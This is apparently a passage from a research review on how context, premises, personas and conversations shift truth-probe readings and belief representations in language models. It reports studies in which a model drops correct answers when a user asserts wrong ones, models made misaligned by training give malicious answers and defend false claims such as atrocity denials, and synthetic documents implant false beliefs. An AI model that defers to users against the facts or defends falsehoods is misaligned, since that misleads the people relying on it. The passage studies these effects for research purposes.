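That calculation probably understates how far the model follows the text. The table's 0.50 averages right and wrong answers together, and right answers alone may score higher without a premise. If they scored 0.58, E3 would be 0.05 and E4 would be 0.95. Schouten and colleagues computed the errors for each item before averaging them, and got 0.21 for E3 and 1.36 for E4. An item's E4 exceeds 1 if the denial moves the hypothesis's score past what it was without a premise.

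Neither account explains the results on the picture prompts, where denying a description raised the probe's score for the hypothesis slightly more than affirming it did. The model has no knowledge of the picture to fall back on, and if it took the denial at face value, the score would not rise. The model's own answers show the same pattern, so the probe can't be the only cause. Someone who calls a description incorrect might be objecting only to a detail, such as the number of children. Schouten and colleagues also note that the wording of the dataset's hypotheses often gives away the right label. But perhaps any mention of children in water simply makes the model rate wet children as more likely, whether or not the text asserts it.

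Irrelevant premises also had large effects. For the science probe in the table, E1 was 1.04 and E2 was 0.90. Stating that "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" is correct changed the probe's output for the hypothesis about as much as a relevant fact did. Training the probe on prompts with affirmed premises reduced these errors to 0.52 and 0.58. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce them, and in Llama2-13b a probe trained without premises had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45. Dividing by a very small premise effect can inflate these ratios, although the averages leave out the most extreme values.

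Schouten and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. In the later layers of the tuned version, the probe's output depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own estimate. They found no layer at which a probe could tell true from false hypotheses without being affected by the premises. These models therefore don't seem to evaluate a statement on its own first and adjust for the context later, at least not in a form that such probes can detect.

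To test whether a premise's position along the truth direction affects the scores of later hypotheses, the researchers took affirmed premises in Llama2-13b and shifted the activations at "correct" and the following full stop towards falsehood in layers 8 to 14. Scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premises and rose for hypotheses that contradicted them. The model therefore uses something along this direction when it evaluates the next statement. The effect is modest, though, and the researchers measured it with the same direction they had used for the shift, not with the model's answers.

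All four models in the study date from 2023 or early 2024 and have 7 or 13 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues found that probes work better on negation as models grow, so larger models may also handle premises better. The prompts also call for a judgement of correctness in every line, and Poulis and colleagues found that such a request can change the truth direction.

### Why the truth of neighbouring sentences might matter

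It may be useful for a model to let one statement affect whether it represents the next as true, even when the two are unrelated. Ravfogel and colleagues base their one-layer model on the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so representing the first claim as false helps a model predict the second.

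The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled each mentioned event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. Of the events labelled as certain either way, about 2.1% were false, meaning certain not to have happened. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be false in 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event, so the figures may show that denials cluster rather than falsehoods.

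The argument about prediction is easier to examine in a toy world. Each training example contains two pairs, such as "capital of France, Paris" and "Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both answers are right, and otherwise the generator picks both at random. If there are very many possible answers, knowing whether the first pair is true reduces the average prediction error on the second answer by

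H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The gain is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are true. At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.72 bits, and at ρ = 0.99 only 0.08.

A transformer (the standard design of language models) with a single layer can exploit this. While reading the first pair, it retrieves the right answer for "capital of France" and subtracts the answer given in the text. The two largely cancel if the text gives "Paris", but a large remainder stays in the activation if it gives "Rome". The model then normalises the activation, dividing it by its length, so a large remainder shrinks everything else. Suppose the signal for "British" has size 1 and the remainder has size 1 after a true pair and 3 after a false one. Normalising reduces the signal to 1/√2 = 0.71 after the true pair and 1/√10 = 0.32 after the false one. The model therefore becomes less confident in what it has memorised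 after a false pair, and the normalised activations of true and false examples become linearly separable.

With ρ at 0.99, a trained model of this kind memorised the right answers within about 1,000 batches of examples. A probe could not separate true from false until about batch 7,500, when the separation appeared abruptly. This happened even when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were true.

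Ravfogel and colleagues then tested the idea on Llama3-8B, using sentences about which language somebody speaks. The model gave the correct completion of a sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. They also computed a mass-mean truth direction and added three times that vector to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct completion, even after false sentences.

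They present this as one way a truth direction can arise, not necessarily the only one. The test on Llama3-8B does not isolate this mechanism, because a model could produce the same result by imitating the earlier sentences without tracking their truth. If the hypothesis is right, a truth direction partly represents how reliable the surrounding text is, and a model could represent that without marking which individual contents the text asserts. The hypothesis might also explain why unrelated facts moved Schouten and colleagues' probes, though not why random letters did. Checking this would require knowing the direction of those shifts, but E2 measures only their size.

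### Rotation and scaling

Context can also change the truth direction itself. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage in the prompt, and recorded the activation just before the first word of its reply. The truth vector is the activation for the true reply minus the activation for the false reply. They then measured the angle θ between the vectors with and without the passage, and the vectors' relative length.

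In early layers the two vectors were nearly at right angles. The angle between them fell sharply in the middle layers, though never to zero, and was smallest near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones. After that it stayed level or grew again, depending on the model and the material.

This matters for any probe fitted on bare statements. Such a probe detects only the part of the new truth vector that lies along its old direction, so the gap it finds between true and false changes by a factor of

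(new length / old length) × cos θ

If a passage made the vector 20% longer but turned it by 60 degrees, the probe would measure only 0.6 of the original gap (1.2 × cos 60°), so a weaker reading would not mean that the model had become less sure. Not every change of setting has this effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that putting plain statements into a chat format shifted a probe's baseline but left its direction intact.

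Passages usually lengthened the truth vector. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, its relative length ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 across eight datasets. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, it was as low as 0.85. In these two larger models, relevant passages usually turned the vector further than random text did, while in the smaller models, relevance mainly affected the vector's length. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training had the clearest effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, they turned the vector about 22 degrees further than random letters did. Dense legal text often had no more effect than random text.

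Because each vector comes from a single statement, it includes the difference between an instruction to support the statement and an instruction to refute it. Some of the rotation may therefore reflect the reply the model is about to write rather than the statement's truth. Adarsh and colleagues could flip models' outputs by steering along these vectors, which fits both interpretations. They also found no consistent link between the changes in geometry and changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False".

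### A character's opinion

When a text reports somebody's opinion, a probe may pick up the opinion instead of the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* for contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth without labelled examples. They gave Chinchilla-70B film reviews, each with either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" added at random. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. Probes that had recovered whether the review was favourable now recovered Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself.

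The method's loss depends only on p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities for the two versions of a question, so it gives the method no reason to prefer the review. Take any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, such as whether a question contains the word "banana". Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives

loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

so a probe for bananas is as good as a perfect probe for truth. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in practice by ending each review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the two words perfectly.

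In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text being classified. Alice had classified earlier texts by topic, but because she disliked capitalism, she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the wrong answer Alice would give on new texts about companies.

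The activations still encoded the reviews' sentiment, which formed smaller groups within the two large clusters for Alice's opinion, and probes trained with labels worked well throughout the study. The failure is therefore in what an unlabelled method selects, not in what the model represents. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the review experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after "Alice thinks" matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion.

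### A character's view and the facts of a story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, set out to separate a character's beliefs from the facts. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers added either the claim that the pitcher contains oat milk or the claim that it contains almond milk. They trained one probe on labels for whether the claim was true in the story, and another on labels for whether Noor would accept it.

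The probes read the outputs of individual attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. In Mistral-7B, probes on many heads outside the first layers predicted whether the claim was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor would accept it, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Noor accepts "almond" only if she saw the swap and "oat" only if she did not, so neither the type of milk nor the word "not" in "does not see" is enough alone, and the outputs of these heads must combine the two.

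To test whether the models used this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of the most informative attention heads in the direction that represented "the character believes it, but it is false". The table shows the share of questions about characters' beliefs that two models then answered correctly.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions of a story right |
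|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushes in random directions had almost no effect. In Mistral-7B, a push towards "the character believes it" alone also had little effect, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a much stronger signal for the facts. Pushing along a direction learned from questions about beliefs also improved accuracy on questions about what an uninformed character would do next, from 30% to 40% in Mistral-7B.

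Part of this improvement could arise if steering only made the model favour whichever answer was false in the story. That would help when the character had missed the change and hurt when the character had seen it. DeepSeek-7B shows this trade-off, with almost no gain when it had to answer both versions of a story correctly. Mistral-7B does better on both versions together, so steering probably did affect how it used the character's perspective.

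*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from Zhu and colleagues' probes that the model keeps the two perspectives apart. It also reports evidence that representations of beliefs become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. There is good evidence that both perspectives are available at the end of a story, but the probes do not show whether the model stores them separately while reading or works out Noor's belief only when a claim about the milk appears.

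### What a user says

In conversation, the other speaker is usually the user. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of what users do in a reply, such as agreeing or objecting, from the effect of any answer they supply. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions. It corrected none of its mistakes when the user asked it to answer again, and two when the user agreed with it. When the user stated the right answer, it corrected 57, and adding an objection raised this only to 65. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the model abandoned 77 right ones.

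Hedging made little difference. Naming the right answer corrected 27.5% of all items on average across everyday rewordings, compared with 29.5% for the wording "I think it's …". The same model largely ignored Shih and colleagues' "unverified rumor", but a hedged statement by the user still expresses the user's own opinion. Force did matter in Tran's dialogues, where objecting without offering an alternative made the model give up 71 right answers and fix only 12 wrong ones.

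Tran also trained a probe to detect whether the first answers were right, and applied it unchanged to the second answers. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. On held-out questions, the score rose by an average of 0.32 when the user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer. In this model, the probe seems to follow the answer the model is sticking to. Llama-3-8B showed a similar, smaller rise on held-out questions, but the result did not hold up in four other models.

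### Conflicting sources under the Jacobian lens

In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B with the Jacobian lens instead of a probe. In 20 prompts, an authoritative source asserted a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the text ended with "Therefore, the claim that … is". In 20 others, a user said they believed a common myth, and the text ended with "Based on my belief, the answer to whether … is". They added up the probabilities that the lens gave to words for truth, for falsity and for uncertainty.

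The researchers first compared these prompts with plain factual ones, then repeated the test with matched wording and found that most of the differences came from the prompts' grammar. Words for falsity surged when sources conflicted, but they also surged when the second source agreed with the first, because "the claim that … is" calls for a word like "true" or "false". False beliefs brought out words for uncertainty, but true beliefs brought out just as many. The words for falsity faded towards the last layer, but the model was not suppressing a verdict, since it stated one in 17 of 20 cases when it continued the text.

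One measure survived, the balance between words for falsity and words for truth:

B = log₁₀(total for falsity words) − log₁₀(total for truth words)

If falsity words have a total probability of 1% and truth words 0.1%, B is 1. Some prompts make both kinds of word more likely, and the subtraction removes most of that shared increase. Across layers 22 to 30, B averaged +0.70 to +1.72 when the sources conflicted and −0.84 to −1.65 when they agreed. It was positive for 18 of the 20 conflicting prompts and negative for 17 of the 20 agreeing ones.

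The disputed claims were all true, so a balance that leans towards "false" is an error. The model favoured the weaker source and often then called true claims false. The weaker source always came second, so the results can't show whether the model gave too much weight to the last speaker or to any denial.

The user's beliefs had a smaller effect. B was higher for myths than for true beliefs by 0.6 to 1.0 at every layer, even though the prompt asked for an answer based on the user's belief. This resembles Nguyen and Salim's observation that models check a claim even when the question is only about what the user believes. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues studied one small model and did not intervene on its activations, so it is unknown whether the balance influences its answers.

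### How the results bear on the four possible answers

Most of these findings fit answer (c), that a model has only a measure of plausibility, as long as that measure depends on the preceding text. Random letters, false neighbouring sentences and a second source's denial all changed how true a statement appeared, and a description of a picture had much the same effect whether the prompt affirmed or denied it. In the science prompts, however, denying a premise undid most of its effect, which shows that the measure depends partly on force.

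A single scale of plausibility explains the results from Zhu and colleagues' stories less well. The same claim about the milk can be true in the story and false according to Noor, and probes can recover both from the activations. This favours either a tag on the content, as in (a), or a selector that chooses between frames, as in (b). The results don't distinguish between these two, because the probes were applied at the end of the text and nobody tried moving the claim from one frame to the other.

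The variation in results across layers, models and wordings gives some support to answer (d), that there is no stable mark. But complete instability is unlikely, because the outputs of probes trained on bare science answers still shifted in the right direction when premises were added, and truth vectors with and without context converged in the middle layers of all four models that Adarsh and colleagues studied.

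All these experiments test affirmation, denial or attribution, and none tests supposition. Schouten and colleagues' prompts would be easy to adapt for this by replacing "is correct" with an instruction to suppose that the premise holds. If a model handled suppositions properly, the score for the hypothesis would rise within the supposition, while the score for the premise itself would stay the same.

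## What truth probes show when a model plays a character

A persona, the character a model is prompted or trained to speak as, differs from the frames discussed so far because the model itself speaks within it. In Zhu and colleagues' story, the model predicts what Noor thinks is in the pitcher. A model playing Noor would have to state her opinion as its own. On the role-play view of chatbots, that statement shows only what the character believes. A truth probe could reveal more, but only if its readings don't simply change with the character. Three studies from 2026 tested this, and their results seem to disagree. In one the readings hardly change, in another they reverse, and in the third they follow the character, but what the probe measures has little influence on the character's answers.

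### Historical characters and outdated beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black chose historical characters because it is fairly clear what such people believed. They used ten real figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, another model wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. These are examples for Darwin:

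| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light waves | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between period errors, such as the claim about the aether, and plain falsehoods, such as the claim about the Sun. Both are false, so a probe that tracks present-day truth should rate them about equally low whichever character the model is playing. A probe that tracks what the character accepts should rate the period errors higher than the plain falsehoods.

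The probe was a logistic regression trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements. It read the activation at the last token of each statement, which the researchers placed in the user's turn. Because further training can stretch or shift a probe's raw outputs, they put all models on a common scale:

calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

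The average false statement scores 0 on this scale and the average true one scores 1. If false statements average −3 in raw units and true ones average 5, a raw score of −1 becomes 2/8, or 0.25. The lift is the change in a false claim's calibrated score, so a claim that rises from 0.25 to 0.30 has a lift of +0.05.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared three kinds of further training. Persona finetuning trains the model on 300 questions answered in character. Character training starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to favor answers that fit the description over its own out-of-character answers, then trains on the character's reflections about itself. The third kind, which doesn't involve role-play, produces emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model give malicious answers about unrelated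 things. After this training, Llama 3.3 70B gave such answers to 6% of open-ended questions. The researchers tested the misaligned models on 13 groups of claims, including denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

They also tested behaviour by presenting a false claim as something the model had said, then either objecting ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asking a question whose answer depended on the claim.

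| Further training | Lift, Llama 3.3 70B | Lift, Qwen 3 8B | Llama defended the claim | Llama reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | +0.09 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that persona finetuning mostly changes a model's statements, while emergent misalignment also changes what the model represents as true. Character training falls between the two, and its effect on the probe readings is clearest in the larger model.

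The lifts in the table are measured in different ways. The figures for character training are the rise in period errors minus the rise in plain falsehoods, and the +0.12 comes from layer 30 of Llama. When tested on ordinary statements in chat format, the researchers' original probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 but worked well at layer 56. There, the same difference is +0.20 for character training and −0.03 for persona finetuning, so the contrast between the two is larger than it appears in the table.

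However, the character-training result depends heavily on the probe. The +0.20 comes from a probe retrained on each trained model, and the original probe gives only +0.04. After character training, the truth direction had a cosine of only 0.40 with the original direction, so the original probe could miss much of the change. Keeping the original direction but recalculating the averages for true and false statements on the trained model gave +0.39. All these figures are positive, but they differ by about a factor of ten. The lift from emergent misalignment is more robust to the choice of probe. For denials of atrocities in Llama, it was +0.29 with a retrained probe and +0.48 with the original one.

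The lift of +0.28 covers only claims about atrocities and the people behind them. For falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", the lift was +0.01. The 56% defence rate covers all 13 groups, and misaligned models often defended false claims even in the groups of ordinary facts. They did not defend everything, since Llama defended true statements only 35% of the time. But a model that defends a false claim about Paris without any change in the probe's reading shows that models can defend claims they do not represent as true. Some claims with large lifts, such as the claim that Stalin was a great leader, are partly value judgements, and a probe trained on cities and translations may respond to something other than truth in them.

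The low defence rate after persona finetuning is ambiguous too. In an example from the researchers' summary, the model, speaking as Darwin, withdraws the claim about the aether, saying he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The prompt describes Darwin as a modest naturalist who acknowledges uncertainty, so the model might back down simply because it is playing him well. But modesty cannot explain the whole result, because the same models defended 65% of claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. They seem to use modern knowledge to decide which of a character's claims to give up, even while in character.

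Probe readings help slightly in predicting which period errors a finetuned model will defend. The model defended about 27% of claims whose readings were one standard deviation above average and 7% of those whose readings were one standard deviation below.

### The protection gap

One of the study's figures seems hard to reconcile with the conclusion that role-play is shallow. When Sturgeon and colleagues used only a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to tell Llama which character to play, they found a protection gap of +0.86, with a positive gap for every character. On a scale where 0 is false and 1 is true, 0.86 would be most of the way to true.

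But the gap doesn't measure a rise. It compares two changes:

protection gap = change in period errors − change in plain falsehoods

Under the prompt, readings fell for every category of statement, including true ones, but fell least for period errors. At layer 30, for example, they fell by 0.91 for period errors and 1.88 for plain falsehoods. The difference is +0.97, although neither moved towards "true". The original probe was unreliable in chat format at this layer, so the example mainly shows how the arithmetic works. The +0.86 comes from layer 56.

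Llama's gap of +0.86 also seems to be in the probe's raw units, not on the calibrated scale. In Qwen 3 8B, 32 questions and answers that hinted at a character's life produced a gap of +1.18 in raw units but only about +0.03 on the calibrated scale. Telling Qwen which character to play also gave +0.03. A raw gap of about 1 can therefore correspond to a very small change in what a model represents as true. The Qwen figures do not show exactly how small Llama's gap is, because Llama's raw units may cover a larger part of the distance between false and true.

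How much the general fall in probe scores matters depends on its cause. Chat formatting alone shifts a probe's baseline, which is why Sturgeon and colleagues prefer comparing statements with each other to using raw scores. If the fall under a persona prompt is the same kind of shift, it isn't evidence about truth, and the gap means that period errors really did move relative to other falsehoods. The evidence that role-play is shallow is therefore stronger for persona finetuning than for Llama under a prompt alone. After persona finetuning, the calibrated lift is small and models usually retract the claims.

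In Llama, some of the effect does not depend on the particular character. With 32 biographical questions and answers, the gap at layer 30 was +0.88. It was +0.67 when the researchers mixed in details from other characters' lives instead, and +0.33 with encyclopedia facts. Talk of historical people may make outdated theories fit the context better, whichever character the model is playing. In Qwen, only details of the right character's life produced a positive gap.

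The researchers also trained a separate probe to distinguish period errors from plain falsehoods. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that the truth probe does not simply measure what a character would endorse. But the new probe may have learned how superseded theories differ from ordinary mistakes in wording or subject, rather than a mark for claims Darwin would accept.

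### Conversations that invert the readings

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question with "Yes" as its reply and again with "No", and read the activation at the reply itself. Their measure is the factuality margin:

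margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If a probe gives 2 to "No" and −1 to "Yes" for the question about sound, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −3. A negative total means the probe's direction now ranks the wrong answers above the right ones.

A simple game was enough to produce this. A user announced "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, and the text gave two examples. The margin then turned negative, even for science questions. The same happened with a probe for ethical and unethical answers. At the reply token, these probes had apparently learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is usually the truthful one in ordinary conversations.

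Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, so that it had to rate factual answers higher in both. Then they replayed two conversations to Gemma. In one, which had already been published, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly stable throughout for general questions, but it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

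Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the result was similar when it wrote its own replies in a new version of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's readings swung back and forth. The changes appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as the probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted in later layers.

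A probe trained on opposite day may still track the expected answer. The game reverses every answer, but a character gives unusual answers about only a few subjects. A direction could therefore separate true from false statements during the game and still follow a character's opinions.

The effect was much weaker when the context was clearly presented as a science-fiction story. This comparison comes closest to testing the difference between asserted and entertained content, because it used similar material framed as fiction. But the story also gave the model no role to play, so the weaker effect could come from either the fictional frame or the missing role. A story in which the model voices a character would help separate the two.

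Lampinen and colleagues also pushed activations along a fixed direction and found that the same push could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. This makes the inversion harder to interpret. A negative margin could mean that the model now represents the wrong answers as factual, or that the direction no longer represents what it did at the start of the conversation.

### Answers that bypass the truth direction

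Neither result shows whether a character's answers depend on the probe readings. Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* by removing the truth direction. The work is a short blog post from November and should count as preliminary. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect exists in at least four model families, but less certain about the mechanism.

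When Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models played a European scholar living in 1500, they labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods they were given that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Their truth-probe readings also moved towards "true". Removing the truth direction reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, although it should have brought the answers back towards normal if they depended on what the probe measures.

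Suppose the persona raises the share of falsehoods the model calls true from 5% to 65%, an effect of 60 percentage points. Even cutting that effect by 13% would lower the share by only about 8 points, to 57%.

Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Shih and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch for confident wording. Ghosh's results were similar when models wrote full sentences and when they acquired the persona through LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights.

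These results suggest that a changed truth reading doesn't produce most of the scholar's answers. Truth could still play a part, because a second copy of the information might survive the ablation, perhaps in a form that no linear probe can find. The method used to find the direction also matters. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean directions affected verdicts far more than those from logistic regression.

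### How far the three studies agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from probing at different positions. Sturgeon and colleagues probe the end of the user's statement, before the model replies. An activation there can represent the statement's truth without reflecting what Darwin would answer. Lampinen and colleagues probe the reply itself, where the activation may also reflect whether the reply suits the conversation. Ghosh's probe at the answer position shows that readings there can closely follow the answer without causing it.

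Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own turn, so position alone is not a full explanation. But their statements still didn't answer a question. In Poulis and colleagues' tests, asking for a judgement, as a yes-or-no question does, changed the truth direction.

The contexts differ just as much. A prompt that names Darwin and describes his knowledge need not mention the aether, whereas a long conversation about consciousness contains many claims closely related to the questions the probe is then tested on, some of them in the model's own turns. Schouten and colleagues found that even one affirmed premise can change the probe's reading for the next statement, so a larger change over a whole conversation is not surprising.

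The word "you" is also ambiguous. An actor playing Darwin who is asked "Are you a naturalist?" should answer yes within the play. Similarly, "Do you experience qualia?" may be a question about the character built up in the conversation, not about Gemma. If so, the question's content has changed along with the frame, and a different probe reading would not show that the model's assessment of any claim had changed. General questions about chakras avoid this problem.

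The two larger studies also compare readings against different baselines. Lampinen and colleagues use a margin, the score of one answer minus the score of the other, which stays the same when both scores fall equally. General facts can therefore look stable in their results even if a role-play prompt lowers all raw readings, as it did in Llama.

The 14% defence rate also does not contradict the scholar's 41% to 89%, because a model can give the period answer when asked but drop it when challenged. The scholar only had to say whether a claim was true, whereas the finetuned characters had to defend a claim after hearing that experts disagreed.

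Ghosh's ablations support the view that ordinary role-play is shallow. If a model can say what a scholar of 1500 would say without using the truth direction, it doesn't need to represent the old beliefs as true. This fits Steele and colleagues' account if the persona sets the router to "what this character accepts". But nobody has located such a router in these experiments, and a general tendency to imitate old books might produce the same answers.

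Ghosh reports that truth readings follow a prompted historical persona, while Sturgeon and colleagues report that they change little, although both tested Llama and Qwen models on outdated beliefs. They may be describing similar data in different terms, since a positive protection gap could count as following the character. But a reading that falls less than others has not necessarily moved towards "true". Scoring both sets of claims with one probe, at the same token and on the same calibrated scale, would show whether the results conflict.

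It is also unknown whether ablating the truth direction would have a larger effect in models that have undergone either character training or emergent misalignment. Ghosh's LoRA test covers only a model that learned to play the scholar. The truth direction would be most likely to influence answers in misaligned models, because the readings for some false claims rise furthest in them.

Another experiment gives behavioural evidence that a persona can control whether a model acts on a claim in its weights. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers used synthetic document finetuning to teach Qwen3-32B that "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". Afterwards the model acted as though X were true only when the system prompt identified it as Qwen3. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. When the researchers supplied the claim only in the prompt,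 the model acted as though Qwen3 believed X but did not act as though X were true.

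## Patching experiments on how belief, fiction and reality are kept apart

Researchers have looked for a router in short texts where one sentence gives a character's belief and another gives the facts. In a text about the colour of Anna's cup, for example, they use patching to find which part of an activation holds the colour and which part determines whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes it to be or the real one. Nobody has located a router in a model playing a scholar from the year 1500, which involves much longer text.

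### Distributed Alignment Search

Most of these experiments use Distributed Alignment Search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method searches for a small part of the activation that carries one particular piece of information. It works as follows:

1. Researchers prepare pairs of texts, such as one in which Anna believes the cup is blue and one in which she believes it is red. They state in advance what the model should answer if the swap carries the colour.
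2. They pick a token, a layer and a number k of directions at right angles to each other. Here k is usually between one and eight, out of thousands.
3. They run both texts and replace the first activation's component along those directions with the second's.
4. They adjust the directions to make the predicted answer, "red", more likely, and repeat this many times. The model's own weights stay fixed.
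5. They test the final directions on new pairs and compare them with random directions.

For a single direction d of length 1, the swap is

new activation = h + [d · (h′ − h)] d

where h comes from the text about blue and h′ from the text about red. With two-entry activations h = (3, 1) and h′ = (1, 5) and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), the difference h′ − h is (−2, 4) and its product with d is 2. The new activation is (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). Measured along d, it now matches the text about red (4.6 in both), and at right angles to d it is unchanged (1.8 before and after). If the model then answers "red", the direction d was enough to change the colour. A set of k such directions spans a subspace, and researchers call it low-rank when k is small.

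### Lookbacks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct finds a character's belief in a story. They isolated subspaces with a related method, which selects from a fixed list of directions rather than learning new ones. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the jar contains.

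According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks whether it came first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup alongside the ID of the drink. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the last token, and attention finds the earlier token with matching IDs, a step the researchers call a lookback. This retrieves only the drink's ID, meaning "the second drink", and another lookback uses that ID to fetch the word "coffee".

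A patching experiment supports this two-step account. The researchers took a second story, in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, and copied the activation at its last token into the original run. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", which is consistent with the activation already containing the drink. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The activation at those layers apparently carried "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

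In another experiment, they swapped the activations at the words for the drinks between two versions of a story told in opposite orders. In layers 33 to 38, the swap made the model answer with the other drink, which indicates that these activations contain the IDs of the character and object. When the story also includes a sentence such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions", the model uses a third lookback, which lets it draw on what Bob knows to answer questions about Carla.

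The researchers ran these tests on 80 stories at a time, using only stories the model had answered correctly, and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. But in the main stories, characters either know what a container holds or don't know, so the model never has to track both a believed drink and a different real one for the same cup.

### A value slot without a frame

Steele and colleagues study that conflict. Their basic text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is" with a colour. After "The cup is", models usually give the real colour. The researchers vary the order of the clauses, as in their other tests. Models without instruction tuning tend to repeat the most recent colour, so the researchers first show them a few solved examples with different verbs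 and sentence patterns.

They used Distributed Alignment Search to find a subspace that controls the answer about Anna's belief, then tested the same subspace on questions about reality. It changed answers about reality almost as effectively as answers about belief, and a subspace trained on reality also worked for belief. If the first subspace carried "blue, according to Anna", it should have had little effect on answers about reality.

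| Model | Accuracy, belief / reality | Transfer between frames | Largest effect of the wrong router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
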